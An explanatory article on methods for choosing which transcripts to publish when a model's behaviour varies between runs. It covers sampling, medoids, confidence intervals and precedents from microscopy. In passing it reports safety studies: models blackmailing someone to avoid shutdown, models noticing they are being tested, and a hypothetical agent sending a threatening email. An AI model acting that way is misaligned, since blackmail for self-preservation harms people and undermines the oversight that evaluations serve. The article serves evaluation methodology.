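# Choosing which transcripts to show when a model's behavior varies from run to run

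## Why one prompt yields many transcripts, and where the choosing happens

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation. Given the same prompt twice, it will usually write two different continuations. They may differ only in wording, or the model may refuse a harmful request in one and carry it out in the other. People who test models therefore repeat their tests. They include evaluators, who measure how often a model does something; red teamers, who try to provoke bad behavior; and developers, who publish a document called a system card with a model to report its tests and behavior. They all end up with far more transcripts than a report can print, so somebody has to decide which few the reader sees.

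A *run* is one complete attempt by a model at a prompt or task. A *transcript* is the written record of a run: the messages, any visible reasoning, and the tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a search engine or a command line.

### Where the variation comes from

Models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

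p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example in which a customer-support model has four possible next tokens, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes from column to column.

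| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The lower the temperature, the more probability goes to the most likely token. At temperature 1, the chance that two independent runs choose the same token here is the sum of the squares of the four probabilities, or about 0.47. The runs are therefore slightly more likely to differ at this token than to agree, and a long transcript has thousands of tokens where they could diverge.

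Transcripts often vary from run to run even when the temperature is set to zero. The formula would divide by zero at that setting, so most software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time, which should produce the same transcript on every run. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the variation to arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and on fast servers that order depends on the size and shape of the batch of requests being processed. When two tokens are nearly tied, those last digits can determine which one scores higher, so another user's request on the same server can change the answer.

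Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of 500 software-repair tasks ten times under twelve combinations of model, surrounding software and temperature, for 60,000 runs in all. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical repetitions. Setting the temperature to zero did not shrink that spread. For DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, it only delayed the median point at which two runs first differ, from token 5 to token 56.

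Hydari and Iqbal point out that, in principle, two copies of a model will write identical text if they have the same weights, input, numerical conditions and seed (the number that starts the random-number generator). A tester who reaches a model through a company's servers controls little of this, and sometimes cannot even set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings for Claude Fable 5.2, and the service rejects some values with an error.

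### How one token becomes a different outcome

In a chat, a changed token may only change a phrase. It can have larger effects with an *agent*, a model that software runs in a loop so that it can call a tool, read the result and act again. The model's context includes what it has already written and what the tools have returned. One different token can alter a tool call and bring back a different result, and the model conditions everything afterwards on that result. Web pages and databases also change between runs, which adds further variation.

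Bjarnason and colleagues observed one such split at temperature zero. The task was to change how Django, a web framework, handles paginated lists. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B matched for 93 tokens, then the first continued "Let me search" and the second "Let me check". The first run searched a single file at an assumed location, put its new code in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded, so an author could truthfully show either a failure or a success.

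That task is not unusual. With one of the two agent frameworks in the study, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. Subtracting 15.5% from 52.9% leaves about 37% of tasks on which five runs would be expected to include both a success and a failure. For those tasks, the person choosing decides which kind of transcript goes into the report.

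How early an agent's runs diverge seems to depend heavily on the model. In the tool-calling tests of *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60% of first divergences fell within the first two steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 100 tasks, each run ten times on four models, reports a different measure, the share of tasks on which runs had diverged by step 2. That share was 50.5% for Llama and 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Longer runs also went with more distinct sequences of actions, with a rank correlation of 0.51 across the four models. On one of the two consistency measures in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, task ambiguity made more difference than the choice of model. Transcripts are thus least likely to resemble each other when tasks are long and loosely specified.

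### Five points at which runs drop out

The *pool* is the set of runs available to choose from, after any losses. A *selection rule* is the procedure, stated or not, for picking transcripts from the pool. Selection starts before an author looks for a good example, because four earlier decisions shape what is in the pool. Most of them appear in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute.

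Someone first decides which runs to launch. In the guide's worked example, the evaluators set 40 hacking challenges and launched ten runs of each. Other designs leave more of this decision to software. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool in which one model invents scenarios meant to draw out a behavior and another plays the user. The choice of model to play the user can change the result a great deal. In one test, the developers planted a quirk in the target model. The quirk raised the target's score by about 1 point over the unmodified model when GPT-5 played the user, and by roughly 6 points when the other models did.

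Some runs crash or hit a limit, and the evaluator decides whether to keep them. Dubois and colleagues filter out empty and incomplete runs before analysis. This is routine, but it can remove most of the variation. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems. In five runs of each of six scenarios, the runs differed mainly in whether they finished. Some ended in an error with no verdict, while those that reached a verdict reportedly agreed. The agreement may not have been perfect, since one scenario, a Wi-Fi setting deep in the menus, produced outcomes in all three categories. Dropping the errors without disclosing it would make the agent look more consistent than it was.

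A *judge*, which is a model or program, then reads each transcript and gives it a label or a score. The *rate* is the share of runs in which a behavior occurs, which in practice means the share the judge scores at or above a threshold. Gupta and colleagues have a judge score each run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, and count a score of 7 or more as an occurrence. They also allow for reporting the average score. Judges make mistakes, and these affect every later step. On 40 transcripts that people had also scored, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. GPT-5 often gave different answers when asked to score the same transcript several times. Cruder judges can miss cases altogether. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals using the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few but missed others that the models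 had phrased differently.

People read only some of the transcripts the judge has scored. Dubois and colleagues call reading everything impractical for large datasets and suggest sampling, either at random or with a purpose. A purposeful sample might include some runs from each score category, some that barely passed, some that succeeded suspiciously fast, and extra runs of any rare but critical kind. Sampling this way is good for finding problems, but an author who later picks an example from the transcripts that were read is choosing from a set that overrepresents unusual runs.

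The last step is to choose which transcripts to print or hand to someone else for study. Most people mean this choice when they talk about selecting examples, and it covers two different jobs.

### Illustrating and passing on

A transcript in a system card usually illustrates what a behavior looks like, and a rate printed beside it can show how often the behavior occurs. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe each output as one sample from a broad distribution and argue that people who see only one tend to over-generalize. They interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models, many of whom routinely sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt. These researchers wanted to know the average output, the spread, where outputs diverged, and the outliers, which are rare but matter most for safety, and a single transcript can't show all of these.

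Passing a transcript on means using it as data for further analysis, such as finding which sentence in the model's reasoning led to its decision. That analysis starts from whatever transcripts were selected earlier. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that one sample of a model's reasoning is not enough for this sort of work. They propose resampling, which means cutting a transcript off at some sentence, having the model write the rest again many times, and seeing how the outcomes change. One experiment used a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. For each of four models, they collected 20 transcripts that led to blackmail and resampled 100 times at each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on the decision.

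Resampling shows what could have followed from each starting transcript, but all the starting transcripts had been chosen from runs that ended in blackmail. It therefore doesn't show whether talk of self-preservation matters more in runs that ended some other way. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues picked one transcript by hand for each of 40 exam questions, always one in which the model gave the answer suggested by a hint but didn't mention the hint. For a study of hiring decisions, they instead generated 500 transcripts for every version of every resume. The right pool of transcripts depends on the question, but in each case the selection rule is part of the experimental method. An analyst who receives one transcript with no account of how it was chosen can't check whether it is misleading, as a reader could by comparing an illustration with the rate.

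### One scenario, twenty runs

Suppose an evaluator runs one scenario 20 times and no run crashes. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the severity of some bad behavior, where 1 means the behavior is absent.

| Severity score | Number of runs | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 2 | 10% |
| 7 | 2 | 10% |
| 9 | 1 | 5% |

The scores add up to 49, so the mean is 2.45, and the median is 1. Three runs score 7 or more, the threshold in *Bloom*, so the rate is 15%.

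The author has room for one transcript. If the author prints a run with the median score, the reader sees a model behaving well. The run nearest the mean has a score of 2 and shows a faint trace of the behavior, which someone skimming might miss. (No run can match the mean exactly, because the judge gives only whole numbers.) The run with the maximum score, a 9, shows a model behaving about as badly as the scale allows. All three transcripts are genuine and come from the same pool, with the same 15% rate. Yet an author who follows the median rule or the nearest-to-mean rule will never print one of the three runs that make up that 15%. Those two rules also leave ties, with twelve runs at 1 and three at 2, so the author needs some further way to choose among them.

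The choice of transcript matters less for some scenarios than for others. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores varied little between runs when the behavior almost always or almost never appeared. They varied most when the average score was in the middle of the scale, where the behavior could appear in one run of a scenario and not in another.

There are five main views about what an author should do with such a pool. One is to draw transcripts at random, so that every run has a known chance of appearing. Another is to use a fixed rule to pick a typical transcript, one near the center of the pool. Some authors instead print the most extreme transcript, the one that scores highest on the behavior of interest. A fourth option is to print a coverage set, several transcripts that together represent the different kinds of run. The last is to publish every run and let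 readers choose.

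## The case for transcripts drawn at random

The argument for drawing transcripts at random, usually giving each the same chance of selection, is that no other method lets readers use the printed examples to draw conclusions about the pool they came from.

In the pool of 20 runs described above, three scored 7 or more for severity. If an author has room for three transcripts instead of one and draws them at random, with every set of three equally likely, severe runs will make up 15% of the printed transcripts on average, the same as in the pool. If the author always prints the three highest-scoring runs, all of the printed transcripts will be severe. If the author picks whatever seems most instructive, nobody, including the author, can work out the average percentage of severe runs.

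A random draw also avoids favoring features that nobody scored, such as length, tone or an odd habit. A rule built on severity scores controls only severity, so it might happen to favor short transcripts or ones where a tool failed. Readers often come to a transcript with a different question from the author's, and only random selection avoids favoring a particular answer to it.

A random draw also takes the choice away from the author. Even an honest author can favor the transcript that is easiest to follow or that best fits the paragraph already written. But the draw removes discretion only if the author can't redraw. Three random transcripts from the example pool include no severe run about 60% of the time. An author who redraws whenever a severe run appears, without saying so, has an 84% chance of getting a set with none within two tries, and 93% within three. To prevent this, the author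 can fix the pool, the number of transcripts and the seed before reading anything, then publish the seed and the list of runs so that others can reproduce the draw.

### Why the rate belongs beside the draw

Three transcripts can't show a rate of 15%, even if the author draws them at random, because the share of severe runs among them can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The author therefore also needs to report the rate and the number of runs behind it, since 3 out of 20 is much weaker evidence than 30 out of 200.

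An interval expresses that difference. If the judge made no mistakes, the rate within the pool is exactly 15% and there is nothing to estimate. Most readers, though, want to know how often the model would do this if someone ran the same prompt again, and 20 runs give only a rough idea. The Wilson interval is a standard way to say how rough. It collects every true rate p that is reasonably compatible with the observed rate p̂, meaning that the two differ by no more than z standard errors:

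|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for p gives the two ends:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.15 and n = 20, the numerator is 0.246 ± 0.184 and the denominator is 1.192, so the interval for the behavior's rate runs from about 5% to 36%. With 30 severe runs out of 200, the observed rate is the same, but the interval shrinks to about 11% to 21%.

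A simpler formula, the Wald interval, is p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed at p̂. For 3 out of 20 it gives −0.6% to 30.6%, but a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval never includes negative rates, so it is the better choice for the small counts common in transcript work.

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent and share one underlying rate. If the 20 runs were five runs each of four scenarios, the interval would usually understate the uncertainty about scenarios of that kind. The interval also doesn't account for the judge's mistakes or any crashed runs dropped beforehand.

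### When the behavior never appears

Suppose instead that none of the 20 runs had been severe. The true rate of severe runs could still be as high as about 15%. This estimate comes from a shortcut called the rule of three, under which something that happens zero times in n runs could have a true rate as high as about 3/n. A reader who sees only the observed rate of 0% might think the model doesn't do it.

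If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no cases appear, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the rate at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

For 20 clean runs, the rule gives an upper limit of 15%, and the exact limit is 13.9%. A model that misbehaved in 15% of runs, the rate in the example pool, would still produce 20 clean runs in a row about 4% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

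The approximation is inaccurate when n is very small, but the exact equation still holds. A few printed examples establish little on their own. A reader who has no information beyond three clean transcripts drawn at random from a large pool can rule out only rates above about 63%.

### Asking how the outputs were picked

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) sets out a template for recording experiments in which people rate the output of a language generation system. It includes a question about how the experimenters selected the outputs, with five possible answers. The updated version, *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), has six. Readers mainly need to know whether each output had a known chance of selection.

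| Answer option in the 2025 form | Does each output have a known chance? |
|---|---|
| Simple random selection by a script | Yes, an equal one |
| Random selection by a script, stratified by given properties | Yes, though it can differ between groups |
| Non-random selection by a script, such as every nth item | Not unless the starting point is random |
| Arbitrary selection by hand | No |
| Selection by hand for balance or variety | No |
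| Other, with a description | Depends on the description |

In 2021, a note under the first option told people not to choose it if their script took every nth output, "which is not random". Belz and Thomson later made that method a separate third option.

Taking every tenth file involves no human judgment, but it isn't a random draw. Suppose an evaluator runs 40 challenges ten times each, as in the guide by Dubois and colleagues, and saves the files in order. Every tenth file is then the tenth run of some challenge, and the first nine runs of each can't be selected. If a server slowed down during each batch of ten, the whole sample would come from the slow end. Starting the count at a random file gives every run the same chance of selection, but the 40 selected runs, one from each challenge, still all have the same number, so whatever the tenth runs have in common will appear in all of the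 sample or none of it.

The datasheet covers outputs shown to human raters, but the same question applies to examples shown to readers of a system card, as does the advice on timing. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the datasheet before the experiment, ideally as part of a preregistration, a public record of the plan made in advance. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) likewise includes the selection of outputs in a list of questions drawn from the datasheet, most of which researchers can answer before a study starts. An author who has already written "three transcripts, simple random selection" has much less freedom to draw another sample.

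### Twenty sessions out of three thousand

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes an appendix devoted to transcript selection. The researchers were trying to make simulated safety tests harder for a model to tell apart from real use. To measure progress, they showed a model one simulated transcript and one real one and asked which looked more realistic. Their main result was how often the model chose the simulated transcript, so it depended partly on which real transcripts they used.

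Four research fellows who weren't involved in the project donated roughly 3,000 transcripts of their work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers kept transcripts with more than five turns. They removed those from sub-agents (helper models that the main agent starts for smaller jobs) and those over 70,000 tokens, which were too long for the smallest model they used as a judge. They then drew 20 of the remaining transcripts at random, giving each an equal chance.

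This is better disclosure than most examples get, but it also shows the limits of a random draw. The 20 transcripts represent only the sessions that passed the filters, not all 3,000. A session of 80,000 tokens had no chance of selection, and an agent has the most opportunity to do something unexpected in long sessions. If long sessions look more or less realistic than short ones, excluding them shifts the result, and drawing at random from the rest doesn't correct that. The appendix doesn't say how many sessions passed, so a reader can't tell whether the filters removed a few or most of them. All of the sessions also came from four people, whose habits may differ from those of other programmers.

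A second random draw from the same donations selected 50 transcripts for an experiment in which the simulator tried to recreate real tasks. This time the filters allowed long sessions but excluded any in which the user had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before a task. Both draws were uniform and started from the same 3,000 transcripts, but they represent different populations because the filters differed. A description of a random draw is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population sampled.

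Ahlqvist and colleagues also chose test scenarios in two ways. They set aside 32 of 181 published scenarios as unsuitable and, for their more expensive experiments, drew 50 of the remaining 149 at random. Results on those 50 are a fair estimate of results on all 149. For the coding experiments, they picked the 12 scenarios that best suited a coding agent and added a reworded version of each. They acknowledge that this selection favors one of their techniques, which runs the model inside real coding software, and that it's unclear how broad a range of scenarios the technique would improve.

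### How "uncurated" became a label

Researchers got into the habit of telling readers how they chose samples as text generators became good enough to be worth cherry-picking. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 with a handful of impressive passages. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted that it had "hand-chosen these samples", called this "meta-cherry-picking", and said it believed the samples were "not too unrepresentative". According to the main text, getting a good sample took a few tries, and about half the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable.

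The sample tables released with GPT-2 had more exact labels. Several showed the smallest and largest models' continuations of randomly chosen test passages side by side, labeled as not cherry-picked. The most famous sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, was labeled as chosen from ten tries. If one sample in ten is that good, ten tries will include at least one about 65% of the time, so the story is evidence that the model can write this well occasionally, not that it usually does. In May 2019 OpenAI also released about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings.

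A year later, the GPT-3 paper made avoiding cherry-picking part of its experimental method. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes a test of whether people could tell the model's news articles from human ones. The outputs were "formatted and selected programmatically to prevent human cherry-picking". Programmatic selection isn't necessarily random, a distinction the datasheet would draw a year later. Participants were right 52% of the time for the largest model, where guessing would give 50%. The two articles printed in full were the one that fooled people most, with 12% accuracy, and the one that fooled them least, with 61%. The paper also gives the average, so readers can tell that neither article is typical.

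An appendix to the same paper shows four "uncurated samples" of poetry, generated after a few prompts had been tried. The label is accurate for the outputs but doesn't cover the prompt, which somebody chose after seeing results. Papers on image generators adopted the same word for grids of pictures that nobody had sorted through, and there too it describes only the outputs.

Once outsiders could use GPT-3, admirers posted the best outputs they could get, and critics circulated failures at least as eagerly. Critics didn't need to search through many runs. At temperature zero, a prompt that leads the model to a wrong answer will produce that answer nearly every time, even if the best of several answers sampled at a higher temperature would usually be right. A transcript drawn at random from the temperature-zero runs would also show a failure, and it would fairly represent that prompt at that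 setting. Critics of research on scheming, in which models covertly pursue their own goals, have raised similar complaints about anecdotes.

### What a few draws miss

The main objection to random draws is that they usually miss the behavior the report is about. In the example pool, the chance that three draws miss all three severe runs is 17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18, or about 60%. The reader would then see three transcripts of a model behaving acceptably or nearly so, even though the selection method was sound. The worst run, the 9, would be missing 85% of the time.

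One reply is to draw more transcripts. The table gives the chance that a draw contains no severe run, first for the example pool and then for a very large pool in which one run in a hundred is severe.

| Transcripts drawn | 3 severe runs in a pool of 20 | 1% severe in a very large pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 99% |
| 3 | 60% | 97% |
| 5 | 40% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 90% |
| 12 | 5% | 89% |

In the example, drawing twelve transcripts gives a 95% chance of including at least one severe run, but twelve is more than half the pool. If only 1% of runs are severe, the same chance requires about 300 transcripts, by the rule of three (3 divided by the rate). Drawing more transcripts therefore works well for common behaviors but is close to useless for rare ones, which are often the reason for testing.

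The other reply is to report the rate beside the transcripts. Three mild transcripts don't mislead readers about how often severe runs occur if they appear with "3 of 20 runs scored 7 or more; 95% interval 5% to 36%". They show what the model does most of the time, but not what a severe run looks like. To show that, an author has to draw separately from the severe runs, which is a simple stratified draw, or choose transcripts on some other principle.

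This second reply is only as good as the judge that produced the rate, and random draws can also help check that judge. Ahlqvist and colleagues used several judges to find places in a sample of 352 transcripts where the model said it was being tested, and compared their results with a human reader's. The human reviewed only the 72 transcripts that at least one judge had flagged, and 65 of those ended up with a rating. They note that the unflagged ones "are not represented", so the comparison can reveal false alarms but can't show how many cases every judge missed. If the reader had also gone through 60 of the other 280, drawn at random, and found nothing, the rule of three would put the missed share of those 280 below about 5%, or 14 transcripts.

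## The case for a typical transcript chosen by rule

If an author draws a single transcript at random from the example pool of 20 runs, there is a 15% chance that it will be a severe run, and a reader who sees nothing else may well conclude that the model usually behaves that way. The argument for a typical transcript is that readers treat a single example as a guide to the next run. If there is room for only one, it should be the one that most resembles the rest of the pool. The author should choose it by a fixed rule, so that anyone with the same pool gets the same transcript and the author has no chance to redraw.

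### Four meanings of "typical"

People can mean at least four things by "typical". The *mode* is the single most probable text. The *median* rule sorts the runs by a score and takes the one in the middle. Another rule takes the run nearest the mean, which can be an average of one score or of many measurements. The *medoid* is the member of the pool with the smallest average distance to the other members:

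medoid = the run j that minimizes Σ_{i≠j} d(i, j) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs and d(i, j) is the distance between runs i and j, which is zero if they are identical and grows the more they differ.

The other three rules are all medoids under some particular distance.

| Rule | Distance that makes it a medoid | Choice in the example pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0 if two texts match exactly, otherwise 1 | All 20 tie, unless some texts are identical |
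| Median | Difference in score | A run with a score of 1 |
| Nearest to the mean | Squared difference in score | A run with a score of 2 |

The differences between a run that scored 1 and all the others add up to 29, against 33 for a run that scored 2, so the run that scored 1 is more typical. If the author squares each difference first, the totals become 157 and 119, and the run that scored 2 is more typical, because squaring gives the few high scores much more weight. "We chose a typical run" is therefore incomplete unless the author also says which distance they used.

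### Why the most probable text can be unusual

The mode, or single most likely outcome, is often atypical when sequences are long. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, which is about 11 million times smaller. But there are roughly 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, so their combined probability is about 8%. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads account for about 97%. Someone shown 100 heads as a typical result would reasonably conclude that the coin never lands tails.

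In information theory, the *typical set* is the large group of sequences that a source's output nearly always falls in. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) argues that long outputs from language models also fall in such a set, which is a vanishingly small fraction of all grammatical text. The most probable text may fall outside the set.

A transcript made at temperature zero can show behavior that most sampled runs don't. It looks representative because it is easy to produce and a second attempt usually gives much the same text. At this setting, software takes the most likely token at every step, which is called *greedy decoding*. Suppose a model opens its reply with "Sorry" 40% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "Here" 30%, and refuses only after "Sorry". With greedy decoding, the model will refuse every time, although it complies in 60% of sampled runs.

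Greedy decoding may not find the mode, which is the single most likely reply. Suppose 40% of replies open with the same first token and go on to refuse, while 30% open with "Sure". If the refusals continue in many different ways, none with more than a 10% chance, then no single refusal has a probability above 4%. If half the replies that open with "Sure" are word-for-word the same, that text has a probability of 15%. Greedy decoding misses it because it chooses the most likely first token without considering the rest of the reply.

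How much this happens with real models depends on the behavior. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, with five runs at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed between runs on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Temperature-0 transcripts would therefore make the model look consistent on many requests where its users would see the replies vary.

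*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), however, reports that prompts which models answered harmlessly under greedy decoding rarely produced harmful replies even at temperature 2, far above normal use. Refusals were less stable. On prompts that the models refused under greedy decoding, 43% of samples at temperature 2 differed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer began with a known refusal phrase. A greedy transcript therefore seems more representative when it shows a harmless answer than when it shows a refusal.

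### What translation researchers use instead

Machine translation offers some of the clearest evidence against using the mode. Translation systems have usually looked for the most probable text with beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the best-scoring ones. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, compared beam search output with 1,000 random samples per sentence, from systems translating between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On text like the training data, the beam search output was among the samples for 54% to 92% of sentences, depending on the language pair. On other text in Sinhala and Nepali, it was among them for only 5% to 8%, and the 1,000 samples together covered less than 1% of the probability on average, so no single translation was likely.

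Earlier researchers had found that the true mode was often an empty string. Eikema and Aziz couldn't compute the true mode, but they found empty translations among their samples for between 3% and 33% of sentences. For those sentences, about 1.2 in 1,000 samples were empty on average. They call the mode "essentially arbitrary" and argue that people should judge a model by its whole distribution. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees, but also examines what causes bad modes and whether methods that search for the mode are still useful.

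Eikema and Aziz recommend *minimum Bayes risk decoding* instead. It draws S samples, y₁ to y_S, and returns the one with the highest average similarity to the whole set:

y* = argmax_h (1/S) Σ_s u(y_s, h)

The candidate h is one of the samples, and u measures similarity. If distance is defined as 1 − u, the sample with the highest average similarity has the smallest average distance, so it is very nearly a medoid. The match may not be exact because the sum includes the candidate's similarity to itself, and some measures give different results when the two texts swap places. An empty translation has almost no chance of being chosen, because it resembles none of the others.

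With 30 samples, the method scored 30.2 on METEOR, a measure of overlap with a human translation, when tested on text like the training data. Beam search scored 29.4 and a single random sample scored 25.9. On other text, the method scored 28.8, beam search 28.6 and a single random sample 22.4.

The chosen output was clearly better than the average one, which is a success for translation but should worry anyone who wants to show what a model ordinarily does. Part of the gap may come from using METEOR both to choose and to grade the outputs. But good translations of a sentence also tend to resemble each other, while bad ones go wrong in different ways, so a rule that picks the most central output filters out the errors. If a model behaves well in much the same way each time and misbehaves in many different ways, its medoid transcript will make it look better than it ordinarily is.

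Recent work on minimum Bayes risk also mostly aims to find better answers, but it clarifies two practical points. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) calls the amount of computation a serious bottleneck, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. An evaluator with 20 transcripts needs 190 comparisons, but one with 1,000 needs 499,500, which is a lot if a language model has to make each of them. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when the outputs are ordinary text, the method can only return one of the samples. If software can convert the outputs into a more structured form, it can often compute a better answer than any sample. Being limited to existing samples suits an author choosing a transcript, since a printed transcript has to be something the model really wrote.

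### Working out a medoid, and changing the distance

Suppose a model refuses a request in four runs and complies in two. Any two refusals are 0.2 apart, the two compliances are also 0.2 apart, and each refusal is 0.9 from each compliance.

- Each refusal has three neighbors at 0.2 and two at 0.9, so its average distance is (0.6 + 1.8) / 5 = 0.48.
- Each compliance has one neighbor at 0.2 and four at 0.9, so its average distance is (0.2 + 3.6) / 5 = 0.76.

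The author prints a refusal. All four refusals tie, so the author needs another criterion to choose among them. A refusal is a sensible prediction of the other runs because it is closer to the rest of the pool than a random draw, whose average distance would be 0.57. But the reader can't tell from it that the model complied a third of the time.

Those distances were given, but in practice the author has to choose how to measure them, and there is no standard method for text. A researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog was always named Fido, and the researcher couldn't say whether that made the stories similar.

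The choice of distance measure can change which transcript the rule picks. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a threatening email in each of three runs. In run A, the agent writes "I can't send that email" and stops. In run B, it writes "I can't send that email without checking the address", then checks the address and sends it. In run C, it refuses in completely different words. The table gives each run's average distance from the other two, based on made-up but plausible values.

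| What the distance compares | Run A | Run B | Run C | Medoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.75 | B |
| Meaning | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | A |
| Actions taken | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | A and C tie |

Judged by wording, the typical run is the one that sent the threat.

Researchers have tried all three kinds of comparison. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) compares meaning using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for similar texts. One version of its method picks the answer nearest the weighted mean, which is the weighted medoid under squared distances. *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026) combines embeddings with ROUGE, a measure of shared wording. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) groups computer programs only by what they do on a fixed set of test inputs, then returns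 an answer from the largest group.

For agents, actions seem the safest basis for measuring the distance between transcripts, since a safety report is usually about what the agent did. Actions won't suit every purpose, because two agents may take the same steps while only one writes that it is hiding something from the user. The bigger risk is that an author tries several distance measures and keeps the one that yields a convenient transcript, which would bring back the discretion the rule was meant to remove. As with a random draw, the protection is to fix the method before reading the transcripts.

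### The precedent in microscopy

Biologists faced this problem long before language models. A paper about where a protein sits inside the cell may rest on hundreds of microscope images but print only one. Markey, Boland and Murphy (1999), in *Towards objective selection of representative microscope images*, proposed choosing that image by rule. Huang and Murphy (2004) describe the method and criticize the usual alternative, picking by eye, as subjective and inconsistent between inspectors.

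The method uses software to convert each image into a list of numbers describing features such as shape and texture. It then averages the lists to find the center of the collection, called the centroid, and ranks the images by their distance from it, nearest first.

To test the method, the researchers contaminated sets of images with ones that didn't belong and checked which images came out as typical. Removing outliers before computing the centroid helped a great deal. Mahalanobis distance also worked better than ordinary straight-line distance:

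d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of features for one image, μ is the centroid, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how they vary together. Dividing by S puts all features on a common scale and avoids counting the same difference twice. This matters as much for transcripts as for images. If an evaluator describes each run by its length in tokens and a severity score from 1 to 10, straight-line distance will depend almost entirely on length.

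In one test, the images showed giantin, a protein of the Golgi complex, which helps the cell sort and ship proteins. The most typical images showed a compact Golgi and the least typical showed a scattered one. The Golgi breaks up before a cell divides, so a minority of healthy cells have a scattered Golgi at any moment. Huang and Murphy rightly present this as proof that the ranking is useful, but a reader who saw only the top image would not learn that the Golgi breaks up.

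Later papers in biology use several of the same rules. *Statistical and visual differentiation of subcellular imaging* calls the image nearest the centroid a "natural choice". *Expansion microscopy of C. elegans* prints the image with the median score wherever one score was enough to rank the images. Many images had several important features with no order of priority, as transcripts often do, and the researchers went back to choosing those by eye.

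*Hypoxic Preconditioning Mitigates Acute Hypoxia Induced MS/VDB Cholinergic Cell Loss* sets a looser test: a representative image must be within one standard deviation of its group's mean, and two researchers who don't know the experimental condition must review it. In the example pool of 20 runs, the mean is 2.45 and the standard deviation is about 2.4, so the 17 runs that score 1, 2 or 4 would pass and the three severe ones would not. Some papers are less specific. *Condensin IDC, DPY-21, and CEC-4 maintain X chromosome repression in C. elegans* says only that a nucleus from a set of 20 to 50 "was chosen".

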